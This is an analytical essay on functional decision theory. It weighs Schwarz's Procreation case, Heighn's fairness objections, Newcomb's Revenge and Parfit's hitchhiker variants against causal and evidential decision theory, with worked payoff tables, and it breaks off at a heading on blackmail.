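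A later paper, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), presents the theories as different methods for building hypothetical worlds. EDT makes large changes to the agent's model of the actual world, CDT makes minimal ones, and FDT is somewhere in between. In the daughter's case, the dispute is about how much FDT changes, specifically whether her father also refrained in the hypothetical world where she refrains.

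The graph in FDT's formula lets an agent calculate without settling these questions. In Procreation, arrows run from the procedure's output to both the daughter's choice and her father's, and from his choice to her existence. She supposes that the output is "refrain" by changing that variable and following the arrows. She never derives anything from the axioms of arithmetic, so no contradiction arises, and her probabilities for the few variables in the graph remain coherent.

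FDT's verdict depends entirely on whether the graph has an arrow from the output to the father's choice. With the arrow, and a father who is 99% reliable, having children is worth $99,000 and refraining $10,000. Without it, the father has a 99% chance of having had the daughter whatever the output is, so having children is still worth $99,000 but refraining is worth $990,000. FDT does not yet include a rule for drawing the arrow. Schwarz calls the theory "still only a sketch", so his claim that it tells the daughter to have children relies on an informal reading of what it means to face the same choice.

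Defenders could use this gap to resist his verdict, but they would find it hard to do so without giving up other verdicts they want to keep. They would need a rule for omitting the arrow to a father who resembled his daughter in every relevant way while keeping the arrow to a twin in the next room.

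## Whether Procreation compares the theories fairly

If the graph has an arrow from FDT's output to the father's choice, an FDT daughter is miserable and a CDT daughter with the same father is happy. Heighn accepts this result but denies that it counts against FDT. In posts from early 2022, and again in a 2023 debate with omnizoid, Heighn objects that Schwarz made the comparison unfair by having the father follow FDT whatever theory his daughter follows.

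### One problem or two

Heighn argues in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* that Schwarz has set two problems, one for each theory. The FDT daughter expects $99,000 from having children and $10,000 from refraining, while the CDT daughter expects $100,000 and $1,000,000 from the same choices. Heighn likens the comparison to criticising CDT because its followers earn less in one problem than EDT's followers earn in another. A commenter under Schwarz's post argued similarly in January 2022 that the payoffs change with the theory, because remaining childless leads to a good life for a CDT daughter but to no life for an FDT daughter.

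But each pair of figures comes from the daughter's own theory, and theories that disagree about a case usually assign different figures to its options. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two. A CDT agent who is 50% sure that box B is full expects $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking two. Nobody concludes from this that the two agents face different problems. If the agents did, Yudkowsky and Soares could not use Newcomb's problem against CDT.

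Heighn's better argument is that the father reasons as the FDT daughter does and not as the CDT daughter does, so only the FDT daughter has a copy of her own reasoning in her past. Whether this difference makes the comparison unfair depends on what fairness requires.

### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares need an account of fairness because they rely heavily on results to judge decision theories. They admit that no theory can beat all others in every setting, since anyone can invent a case that punishes its followers. One of their examples is a rule that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor rewarded only the people who used this rule, they would get rich, but the rule would be no more sensible. So Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals to cases where the agent has accurate beliefs and what she gets "depends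 only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They call such cases fair problems.

This definition rules out a predictor who scans an agent's brain, finds that she follows CDT and punishes her for it. It also rules out rewards for what she would do in some other problem. Newcomb's problem meets the definition, they say, because the predictor punishes people for taking two boxes, not for being rational.

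The definition in the draft that Schwarz refereed also counted the agent's counterfactual behaviour. This matters when the boxes are transparent. An agent who finds box B empty gets only $1,000 because of what she would have done if she had found it full. Read literally, the later wording would make that problem unfair, so Yudkowsky and Soares presumably still mean to count what an agent would do.

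By this test, Procreation looks fair too. The father does not examine his daughter's theory, and he would have made the same decision whoever she turned out to be. Whatever theory a daughter follows, she will be just as miserable if she has children and just as happy if she doesn't. One could say, in the style of Yudkowsky and Soares, that the case punishes people who have children, and that FDT's followers suffer only because they have them. In the 2023 debate, Heighn said instead that Procreation punishes people for following FDT, not for the decisions FDT makes. That is a mistake if "depends" has its ordinary meaning.

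FDT's defenders can judge a theory by whether its followers would have done better if it had recommended something else. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because its followers would have found the million if it had recommended taking one box. FDT passes it in Procreation. If FDT had recommended refraining, its followers would mostly not have existed, and their prospects would have fallen from $99,000 to $10,000.

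The CDT daughter even benefits from FDT's advice. Her father followed it, which is probably why she exists, and she is happy because she doesn't follow it herself. If FDT had recommended not having children, both daughters' prospects would have been worth $10,000. FDT's daughter would then have done as well as CDT's, but both would have been worse off than they are now.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game that resembles Procreation. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their name for an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, while people who follow other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares find this intuitively unfair to Fiona, and would compare her with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. In Schwarz's Procreation case, the father is also an FDT agent, whatever theory his daughter follows. By the same standard,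 a CDT daughter should have a CDT father. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not know of a principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

### Three fathers and two daughters

Heighn tries to make Procreation a fair comparison in two ways, first by giving both daughters a CDT father and then by giving each a father who follows her own theory. The table compares these cases with Schwarz's. It assumes that every father does what his theory recommends, and that an FDT father has a reason to have a child, perhaps because he suspects his own father reasoned as he does.

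| Father's theory | Daughter follows FDT | Daughter follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| FDT (Schwarz's case) | She has children and is miserable: $100,000 | She refrains and is happy: $1,000,000 |
| CDT (Heighn's mirror case) | She would refrain, but never exists: $0 | She would refrain, but never exists: $0 |
| Same as the daughter's (Procreation*) | She has children and is miserable: $100,000 | She would refrain, but never exists: $0 |

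The mirror case does not work as *Defending Functional Decision Theory* claims. According to Heighn, an FDT daughter with a CDT father refrains from procreating and has a happy life, while a CDT daughter almost certainly never exists. But a CDT father refrains because a child would make him miserable, whatever theory his daughter would have followed, so neither daughter exists. If he makes a mistake 1% of the time, each daughter has a 1% chance of existing and would then refrain, so each has an expected payoff of $10,000. Heighn assumes that the FDT daughter exists when judging how happy she is, but does not make the same assumption for the CDT daughter.

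No other father would produce a mirror image, in which the FDT daughter does better, as long as his decision doesn't depend on his daughter's theory or on what she would do. The probability that he has a child, e, is then the same for both daughters. If H and M are again the values of the happy and miserable lives, a daughter who refrains has prospects of e × H and one who has children has prospects of e × M. H is greater than M, so refraining is never worse. A CDT daughter always refrains, so she always does at least as well as an FDT daughter with the same father.

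### What changes in Procreation*

In Procreation*, the father's choice does vary with the daughter's theory, because she has reason to believe he followed her "very decision procedure". FDT families have children and live miserably, while CDT families die out. If the father is 99% reliable, the FDT daughter's prospects are worth $99,000 and the CDT daughter's $10,000. Heighn concludes that FDT beats CDT.

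But the comparison changes both the daughter's theory and her father's. When both follow FDT, her prospects are $99,000. If she followed CDT and her father still followed FDT, they would rise to $990,000. If he followed CDT too, they would fall to $10,000. Only the change in the father's theory lowers her prospects, and neither she nor anyone who teaches her can bring it about. The result would interest someone choosing a theory for a whole family, but it is less clear why it should interest a daughter deciding whether to have children.

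Yet Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of comparison in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which many people who reject FDT find troubling for CDT. They compare a pair of CDT agents with a pair of FDT agents, so the other party's theory again changes with the agent's. Suppose the other prisoner is always an FDT agent who believes she is playing against her twin. She cooperates, so an FDT agent who also cooperates gets $1,000,000, but a CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. CDT now does better, as it does when the father always follows FDT. Anyone who thinks it is fair to test CDT with a twin who follows the same theory as the agent has some reason to accept a father who does too.

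Even so, Procreation* helps FDT less than Heighn suggests, because Heighn counts only the daughter. Her father faced the same choice, and having her made him miserable. Suppose he would have existed in any case and neither of them makes a mistake. The FDT father and daughter get $100,000 each, while the CDT father has no daughter and gets $1,000,000. FDT therefore gives the daughter a life and $100,000, but leaves her father with $900,000 less than he would get under CDT.

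FDT does better in longer families. If a line has room for n generations and everyone in it follows FDT, their lives are worth n × $100,000 in total. A CDT line ends with its founder, who gets $1,000,000, so the FDT line has the higher total once it has more than ten generations. An FDT agent who doesn't know her place in the line also has children when there is room for more than ten generations, because she weighs all the places she might occupy equally and so chooses whatever gives the line the highest total.

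Real families would presumably fall between the cases in the table, with children often but not always reasoning as their parents do. Suppose that half of all fathers follow each theory, and that a possible daughter would share her father's theory with probability c. Only FDT fathers have children. A possible FDT daughter has an FDT father with probability c and would be miserable, so her expected payoff is c × $100,000. A possible CDT daughter has an FDT father with probability 1 − c and would be happy, so her expected payoff is (1 − c) × $1,000,000. If c is 0.5, these payoffs are $50,000 and $500,000. FDT does better only if daughters would share their fathers' theory more than about 91% of the time.

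### Whether being rational has to pay

omnizoid thinks that complaints about fairness miss the point. When Heighn said that FDT's followers could not possibly do better than having children, omnizoid answered that they could do better by following CDT and enjoying a childless life. Heighn replied that following CDT "wasn't an option", because the daughter was choosing whether to have children and not which theory to follow. But refraining was an option. A daughter who exists and refrains gets $1,000,000, and Heighn can deny that an FDT daughter would get this only by supposing that her father would have refrained too. omnizoid rejects that supposition.

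omnizoid adds that a theory of rational choice need not benefit its followers. If gangs roamed the streets beating up FDT's followers, for instance, FDT could still be correct. This is a reasonable reply to Procreation*, where CDT families die out. But it works equally well for a defender of FDT, who can say that the daughter in Schwarz's case is rational and unlucky. If payoffs cannot settle which theory is correct, the case against FDT has to rest on the judgement that a woman who already exists has no reason to make herself miserable.

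Heighn sees no difference between asking what kind of agent to be and asking what to do, because people can only do something if they have a decision procedure that does it, and anyone with that procedure will do it. The procedure and the action do go together, but a reason to become a certain kind of agent may not be a reason to act as that agent acts. The philosopher Derek Parfit, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer move him. When the robber tortures him, the man begs him to go on. Taking the drug is rational, but it would be odd to call everything the man does under its influence rational.

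Heighn's principle doesn't clearly favour FDT in Procreation. Suppose the daughter asks what kind of agent she would like to be. Her father would have had her whatever kind she was, so she should want to be someone who refrains, and by the principle she should refrain. She reaches the opposite answer only if she can also choose what kind of agent her father was.

A similar difficulty affects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about a hypothetical daughter. They say that followers of all three theories would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want out of life. They imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children adopt the "correct" theory and do worse. But in Procreation, a father who followed FDT and loves the daughter he had should hope that she follows causal decision theory.

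### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz doesn't accept that Newcomb's problem is any fairer than the cases FDT's defenders complain about. He points out that a causal decision theorist will say the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control at all. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the contents depend on the agent's decision procedure, but a causal decision theorist doesn't count that as control.

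Schwarz later devised a case called Newcomb's Revenge to argue the point further. An agent may take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A demon has tried to find out what she would do *in Newcomb's original problem*. The demon has left the opaque box empty if she would take one box there, and has put $1,000,000 in it if she would take two. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, as he confirmed to a commenter. But people committed to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000, while people committed to taking two get $1,001,000.

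Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated a similar case, in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their definition excludes it because the reward depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter. Newcomb's demon favours people disposed to take one box and the mind reader favours people disposed to take two, so he finds the cases completely analogous.

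Newcomb's Revenge does differ from the original problem in one respect. In the original, the demon predicts the choice the agent is now making, so an agent who thinks about her decision procedure can take this into account. In Newcomb's Revenge, her procedure's output for the present problem has no effect on the million. Excluding Newcomb's Revenge therefore makes sense if the aim is to test how well a theory handles the problem an agent faces. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT's followers end up richer, and how rich people become can depend on what they would do in other situations.

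How much this matters depends on how common the two problems are. Suppose that both demons are right 99% of the time.

| | Would take one box in Newcomb's problem | Would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff in Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Expected payoff in Newcomb's Revenge | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Total for facing each once | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

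Someone who faces each problem once earns $1,000 more if she is disposed to take two boxes. Being disposed to take one box earns more only if Newcomb's problem makes up more than about 50.03% of these encounters.

An FDT agent who knew that she would face both Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. The second demon's forecast also depends on what her procedure outputs there, so she would take that into account and choose the option with the larger total payoff. FDT does not require its followers to take one box regardless of what else depends on that choice. Newcomb's Revenge hurts only FDT agents who don't expect it, or who think it too unlikely to affect their choice.

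A commenter argued in April 2023 that Newcomb's problem is much more common than cases with vengeful demons, because people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them. Schwarz wondered how much of this argument depends on treating people as caring only about money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about others, their own integrity and doing the right thing, which can lead them to cooperate without FDT. The commenter may still be right about how often a disposition to cooperate benefits people, but this gives no reason to follow FDT in Procreation, where the father did not judge his daughter's character.

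### Rival measures of success

Much of this disagreement is about how to measure a theory's success. Schwarz distinguishes how well agents do in the situations they face from how well they do when we also count how their dispositions affect which situations they face. For the second measure, he imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get as much utility as possible over its lifetime. A third measure is the average utility of everyone who follows a theory. If the father is 99% reliable, these measures give the following results.

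| Measure | Schwarz's case | Procreation* |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a daughter who exists and faces the choice | CDT wins, $1,000,000 to $100,000 | CDT wins, $1,000,000 to $100,000 |
| Average over possible daughters, with $0 for those who never exist | CDT wins, $990,000 to $99,000 | FDT wins, $99,000 to $10,000 |
| Score of an agent whose engineer sets her theory before her father decides | CDT wins, $990,000 to $99,000 | FDT wins if only the daughter's life counts |

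CDT agents do better than FDT agents by every measure in Schwarz's case. In Procreation*, they still do better if we count only daughters who exist, because the few CDT daughters born by mistake are happy. FDT agents do better on average only if we also count the many CDT daughters who were never born.

The engineer's score depends on whom the engineer designs and whose lives count. An engineer who designed only the daughter could not change her father, and would give her CDT. To meet the conditions of Procreation*, the engineer would have to design the father too, and would then have to decide whether his life counts. If both lives count in a family of two, choosing CDT would make sense, because the father loses more than the daughter gains.

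An engineer could also change what the agents want. Schwarz says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. A CDT father who wanted a daughter badly enough would have one. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn compares this strategy to improving a chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The comparison is fair if the task is to find the best choice for an agent with given preferences, as in Procreation. It is less persuasive if the task is to design an agent, because an engineer can choose both the agent's preferences and its decision theory and will judge the design by how the agent fares.

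Schwarz thinks it is more adequate to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. He expects selfish CDT agents to generally do better by this measure, but admits he cannot prove to an opponent that it is the right measure.

In October 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's post proposed settling the matter with code, by treating each thought experiment as a unit test, a small automatic check that programmers run. A theory would receive a problem and return a strategy, which a second program would score. The theory would pass if no other strategy scored higher. The commenter claimed that FDT passes every such test and that other theories do not. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing.

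Procreation shows why he is right. The scoring program has to include a father. If the father always runs FDT, refraining scores $990,000 and having children scores $99,000, so FDT fails. If the father runs whatever strategy the program is scoring, refraining scores $10,000 and having children scores $99,000, so CDT fails. The programmer has to choose between these fathers before running the test, and Heighn and Schwarz disagree about which one to choose.

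Caspar Oesterheld argues more generally, in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a plausible theory. If so, anyone who argues for a theory from its results has probably already assumed something close to that theory. In the second row of the table, for example, the average over possible daughters in Procreation* is exactly what FDT tells each daughter to maximise, so FDT could not have lost.

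One defender of FDT disagreed with Oesterheld and proposed an experiment to show that EDT, at least, is wrong. It would run the termite blackmail case with 1,000 players. Half of them have termites, which cost them $1,000,000 each. If all the players would pay, as EDT advises, the letters go to the 500 without termites, who pay $1,000 each, and the average loss across all players is $500,500. If all the players would refuse, the letters go to the 500 with termites, and the average loss is $500,000, which is $500 less.

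But among the players who receive a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 each and those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. An evidential decision theorist can argue that these are the right people to compare, because only they have to decide whether to pay. The experiment would produce both sets of figures, but it would not settle which comparison is right.

Some people who judge decision theories by their results require success in more than one problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, observes that EDT's followers tend to end up far richer than CDT's in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this does not vindicate EDT because their success does not generalise. Yudkowsky and Soares could welcome this standard, since they claim that FDT succeeds in a wide range of problems where EDT or CDT fails. But that range might also include cases with FDT fathers and vengeful demons. To exclude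 these cases, they need a test of fairness that someone who rejects FDT could accept, and they acknowledge they have no formal test. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading of their definition on which FDT often does better in the long run, but he calls it "very special and peculiar" and tailored to FDT. If Heighn's complaint about Procreation relies on that reading, it protects FDT from the case but weakens the argument that FDT is correct because its followers get more utility.

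## Parfit's hitchhiker and other cases with a rescuer

Heighn objects that the father in Procreation follows FDT whatever theory his daughter follows. This objection does not apply to Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver decides whether to rescue a traveller by judging what that particular traveller will do, so anyone who would pay for the ride can expect to get it, whatever theory leads her to pay. Defenders of FDT usually use the case to support the theory, but opponents can use it too.

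### The traveller's choice

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she would withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver will have no way of making her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether she should pay once she is safely in the city.

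A CDT traveller doesn't pay, because once she is in the city, refusing can't put her back in the desert. An EDT traveller doesn't pay either. She takes it as given that she has arrived, so learning that she was about to lose $1,000 would only be bad news. Both can work out in the desert how they will reason in the city, so neither can honestly say that she will pay. The driver sees that they are lying and leaves them to die.

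An FDT traveller pays. She runs her own decision procedure in the desert, so the driver does not have to run it. As Academian and Heighn explain in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, she uses a model of her own future decisions to predict what she will do in the city. If her procedure outputs "pay", she predicts that she will pay and can truthfully say so. If it outputs "refuse", she predicts that she will refuse, and the driver can tell from her face. Both runs of the procedure take place in one head, a few hours apart, so the dependence between them is easier to accept than a dependence between a daughter's decision and her father's.

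This explanation assumes that travellers can predict whether they will pay. A CDT traveller who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would not be lying, so a driver who could only detect lies would take her to the city, where she would keep her money. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out this case by assuming that CDT and EDT agents are smart enough to foresee their own choices. In the calculations below, the driver's reliability, p, accounts for errors caused by travellers' wrong expectations as well as by misread faces.

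The EDT traveller refuses to pay only because she knows where she is. Suppose heatstroke has left her unable to tell whether she is in the city or still in the desert and dreaming of it. Travellers who would pay are usually in the city, so deciding to pay would be strong evidence that she is there, and she would pay. She would therefore do better if she never found out that she had arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about transparent boxes, where an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. They find this alarming, since economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off.

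### The objection without the FDT father

A commenter under omnizoid's last post in the 2023 debate suggested replacing Procreation with a hitchhiker who has already reached the city, because the same argument would work there without being open to Heighn's criticism. Someone replied that they agreed, but that the hitchhiker also acts beforehand and so, unlike the daughter, has a time when she can try to be rational.

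The objection is that once the traveller is in the city, she will have $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. Paying cannot bring about a rescue that has already happened, so by following FDT she gives away $1,000 for nothing. Heighn cannot answer that the case singles out FDT's followers, because the driver doesn't care which theory a traveller follows. Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly call the case unfair either, since it is one of their main examples of FDT's success.

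The FDT traveller's calculation has the same form as the daughter's. Let L be the value of her life, F the fare, and zero the value of dying in the desert. If her procedure outputs "pay", the driver rescues her with probability p and she ends up with L − F. If it outputs "refuse", the driver rescues her only by mistake, with probability 1 − p, and she keeps L. She pays if

p × (L − F) > (1 − p) × L

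which rearranges to

p > L / (2L − F)

With a life worth $1,000,000 and a fare of $1,000, the accuracy threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.5003, so a driver who predicts only slightly better than a coin toss is reliable enough.

The formula for Procreation\* was p > H / (H + M), where H was the value of the happy life and M the value of the miserable one. Replacing H with L and M with L − F makes the two formulas identical. The daughter's equivalent of the fare is what she gives up by having children, which is $900,000 on Heighn's figures. A traveller facing a $900,000 fare should pay only if p exceeds 1,000,000 / 1,100,000, or about 0.91, which is also the daughter's threshold. The verdict on the daughter requires a much more reliable father only because her "fare" is so much higher.

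If the driver is 99% reliable and the fare is $1,000, travellers fare as follows.

| | Travellers who would pay | Travellers who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rescue | 99% | 1% |
| Payoff among the rescued | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average over all travellers | $989,010 | $10,000 |

An opponent of FDT who moves from Procreation to the hitchhiker can therefore no longer say that CDT's followers do better by every measure, as they did in Schwarz's case. Here they do better only among the rescued, by $1,000 each, and very few of them are rescued. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents." Of 1,000 travellers who would refuse to pay, about 990 die.

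They also call the case "precisely equivalent" to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the expected payoffs support this. An agent who would leave the $1,000 when she sees a full box has an expected payoff of $990,010, and one who would take it has $11,000, assuming that both would take the $1,000 if the other box were empty. Each figure is $1,000 more than the corresponding traveller's, because the agent with the boxes starts with nothing and can gain $1,000, while the traveller starts with $1,000 that is no use to her if she dies.

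A driver who is 99% reliable and won't accept less than her asking fare could charge an FDT traveller up to about $989,900 before refusing became the better output. Suppose instead that the driver would settle for $1,000 and asks for more only when she predicts that the traveller will pay it. A traveller whose procedure outputs "refuse any fare above $1,000" then still gets a ride, so FDT recommends refusing the higher fare. Procreation doesn't allow this kind of bargaining, since nobody can offer the father a less burdensome way to have a child.

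### A driver who consults the theory

Suppose instead that the driver ignores the traveller's face. She has read about FDT, works out whether it recommends paying, and rescues everyone she meets if it does and no one if it doesn't. She is again 99% reliable.

An FDT traveller's calculation does not change, because the driver's decision still varies with the output she supposes for her procedure. The driver now picks up a CDT traveller because FDT recommends paying. She then keeps her money, so her expected payoff becomes 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

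| | FDT traveller | CDT traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Driver predicts this traveller, fare $1,000 | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| Driver consults FDT, fare $1,000 | $989,010 | $990,000 |
| Driver predicts this traveller, fare $900,000 | $99,000 | $10,000 |
| Driver consults FDT, fare $900,000 | $99,000 | $990,000 |

With the $900,000 fare, the case has the same figures as Procreation\* if the driver predicts what this traveller will do, and the same figures as Schwarz's Procreation if the driver consults FDT. The father in Schwarz's case is like the driver who consults FDT, because he acts on what the theory recommends without considering what his daughter will do.

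So neither driver gives an opponent of FDT everything he wants. If the driver predicts the traveller, Heighn has no complaint about fairness, but FDT's followers do far better on average. If the driver consults FDT, CDT's followers do better on average, but Heighn can again complain that only FDT's followers have their own reasoning affect the driver's decision. With either driver, FDT tells the traveller to pay once she has reached the city, even though paying costs her money.

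It would be strange for a driver to study decision theory before rescuing people, but the same structure can arise without a desert rescue. In May 2020 a commenter under Schwarz's post described a dog walker named Fred and his customer Alice. Schwarz restated the example, and the commenter accepted his version. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him return it. She convinces him that before paying him on Monday, she worked out that FDT would recommend he return the $9 on Friday. This amused her so much that she paid him the full $20. Otherwise she would have paid him only $10.

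If FDT recommends returning $9, Fred probably received $20 and ends up with $11. If it recommends keeping all the money, he probably received $10. FDT therefore recommends returning the $9, although Fred has had the $20 since Monday. The commenter asked whether Fred is supposed to hallucinate a different sum in his wallet when he considers keeping the money.

Neither the commenter nor Schwarz says how reliable Alice has to be. Suppose she acts in line with FDT's recommendation with probability p, and asks for $9 back only if she has paid $20. Returning the money is then worth 11p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + p dollars, and keeping it is worth 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p dollars. Returning it is better if p is above 10/11 (about 0.91).

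The case of Alice and Fred has the same structure as Schwarz's Procreation, with small sums of money in place of lives, so the threshold is the same as the daughter's. Fred can count on $10 whatever happens, which corresponds to never existing. Keeping the full payment puts him $10 above that level, and returning the $9 puts him $1 above it. This ten-to-one ratio is the same as the ratio between Heighn's happy and miserable lives.

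The commenter suspected that Newcomb's problem is worded to make taking one box sound right, because the greedy are denied a huge gift, as in a children's story. He therefore made the $20 something Fred has earned, not a favour. He also thought the case fair by any normal definition, since what Alice does has nothing to do with which theory Fred follows. Heighn would presumably say of Alice, as of the father, that she should consult the theory Fred actually follows.

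### Removing the promise, the gratitude and the low fare

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, many people feel that paying the driver is the rational choice. The claim that the daughter should make herself miserable is much harder to accept. The same formula covers both cases, so the difference must come from something it leaves out. The traveller has made a promise, she owes the driver her life, the fare is small, and she was already alive when the driver found her. Changing these details one at a time shows how much each contributes to the difference.

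Suppose that the traveller is unconscious. The driver scans her brain, predicts that she would pay on waking up in the city, and takes her there. FDT still recommends paying, because the driver's decision depends on what the traveller's decision procedure outputs in the city. But the traveller has not promised to pay, and the $1,000 now seems like a charge for a service she didn't request. She may well want to pay it out of gratitude.

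In a variant of the case, the driver is replaced by an automatic car whose builder died long ago, and the car burns the fare. Nobody gains from the payment, and there is nobody to thank. The traveller's situation is then very similar to that of the agent in front of two transparent boxes, who leaves $1,000 behind for no one's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think this agent should take both boxes. They ask why anyone would pay the driver but take the extra money, and suggest that the desert makes death vivid or that refusing to pay feels like betraying a rescuer. They conclude that intuitions so easily swayed by presentation deserve little trust.

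That conclusion also weakens their own case. If people favour paying because they dislike betrayal, the hitchhiker case shows that people value loyalty and doesn't support the idea that one should choose the best output for one's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that FDT's followers survive more often, but they can't also count the popularity of paying as evidence for FDT.

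Another variant restores the promise and the human driver but raises the fare to $900,000. The traveller might have to spend most of her remaining life working for the driver. FDT's verdict is the same as before if the driver is more than 91% reliable. But many people who would readily pay $1,000 would probably doubt that a promise to pay $900,000, made to escape death, was binding. A good part of the resistance to FDT's verdict in Procreation seems to come from how much the agent has to give up.

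Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case that involves no promise or gratitude. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you and guesses whether you will painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking. He wakes you if he guesses that you will, and otherwise lets you sleep. His guesses are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for you. The blogger argues that under FDT you should cut off the leg when the thirty years are up, and calls this crazy because by then the odds that you are awake are already 100%.

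With p at 0.999, the formula makes cutting off the leg the better output whenever your whole waking life with the amputation is worth more than about a thousandth of its value without it. Thirty good years at the start of that life would be enough by themselves. An FDT agent would therefore accept far worse than the loss of a leg if the predictor had made her waking life depend on it.

Like the traveller, the sleeper existed before anyone made a prediction about her. A traveller in the desert wants to live and can hope that she will pay later, so when she does pay, she completes a deal she was glad to make. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes that verdicts like FDT's rest on a consideration outside decision theory, something like "cooperating with your past self". This gives the traveller a reason to pay but gives the daughter no such reason,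 since she had no past self when her father made his choice.

One can weaken this last feature too. Suppose the driver finds a newborn baby and rescues it only if she predicts the adult it becomes will pay her. The adult owes her life to the rescue, but she never agreed to the deal or even hoped for it. Some people would still pay, perhaps out of gratitude, but it would be odd to call this keeping faith with the baby. To remove prior existence altogether, the driver would have to create the traveller as well as rescue her, which would make the driver almost a parent.

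FDT gives the same verdict in all these cases, as long as the rescuer is reliable enough and the traveller prefers paying to dying. People's willingness to pay probably varies from case to case. A defender of FDT can attribute this variation to unreliable intuitions, and an opponent can say that people were responding to honesty and gratitude all along. The opponent's account has the advantage of also explaining why the daughter's case seems so different.

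### Changing what the traveller wants

Schwarz's idea of building a CDT agent with different desires fits this explanation. If a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is the best choice by CDT's standards. If a blackmail victim is so proud that he would rather be ruined than give in, he refuses to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone.

Schwarz does not apply the idea to the hitchhiker, but it extends easily to that case. Suppose that breaking her word would be as bad for the traveller as losing $5,000. Once in the city, a CDT traveller with this attitude pays the $1,000, because refusing would be worse for her. She can foresee this in the desert, so she tells the truth when she says she will pay, and the driver takes her.

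Honesty gives the traveller a better reason to pay than concern for others does. The fare only moves $1,000 from the traveller to the driver, so a traveller who cared about each of them equally would be indifferent between paying and refusing, unless the driver needed the money more. But an honest traveller who would give up at most $5,000 to keep a promise would not pay a fare of $900,000, so she would die if the driver insisted on it. An FDT traveller would survive if the driver could predict her choice reliably enough.

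This approach also separates the hitchhiker from Procreation, as many people's judgements do. An honest CDT traveller pays because she has promised to, while an honest CDT daughter refrains from having children because she has made no promise to have them. Schwarz admits that his agent would also take both transparent boxes and miss out on the million, but he thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

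In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn objects that Schwarz has changed the problem instead of solving it. Once each prisoner cares about the other's sentence, the payoffs change, and so does the game's equilibrium (the pair of choices from which neither prisoner would gain by switching alone). CDT still gives the same answer to prisoners who care only about themselves. Heighn adds that Schwarz needs a different adjustment for each problem. Altruism helps with the twins, but it wouldn't stop a victim from paying a blackmailer, so Schwarz has to add pride. Heighn thinks a good decision theory should not need such repairs. The commenter who proposed testing decision theories with code made a related complaint, that adjusting the utility function abandons the distinction between goals and strategies.

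Heighn is right that the honest traveller faces a different problem. Academian and Heighn's version stipulates that traveller and driver are both perfectly selfish, and under CDT a perfectly selfish traveller should refuse to pay, however Schwarz changes the desires of other travellers. But the stipulation removes the reason ordinary people would give for paying. Most people have little experience of being perfectly selfish, so it is hard to say how far their judgement about the original story carries over to someone for whom a promise means nothing.

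In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a way to keep both CDT and the traveller's selfish desires. He suggests applying expected utility to anything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules, and calls the causal version of this view Global CDT. On this view, the right act and the right character are each the one that causes the best expected results. A selfish traveller should therefore be someone who pays, because that character gets her out of the desert, but when she pays, she performs the wrong act. MacAskill denies that this is a contradiction, because he is calling the act irrational and the disposition behind it rational.

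Under Global CDT, the daughter's case also differs from the traveller's. The driver responds to the traveller's character, which gives the traveller a reason to be someone who pays. Schwarz's father doesn't respond to his daughter's character, so she should both refrain and be someone who refrains. The drawback is that Global CDT yields no single piece of advice for the traveller in the city. It implies that she should not pay, but also that it is good that she is the sort of person who will.

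### Blackmail and Bomb

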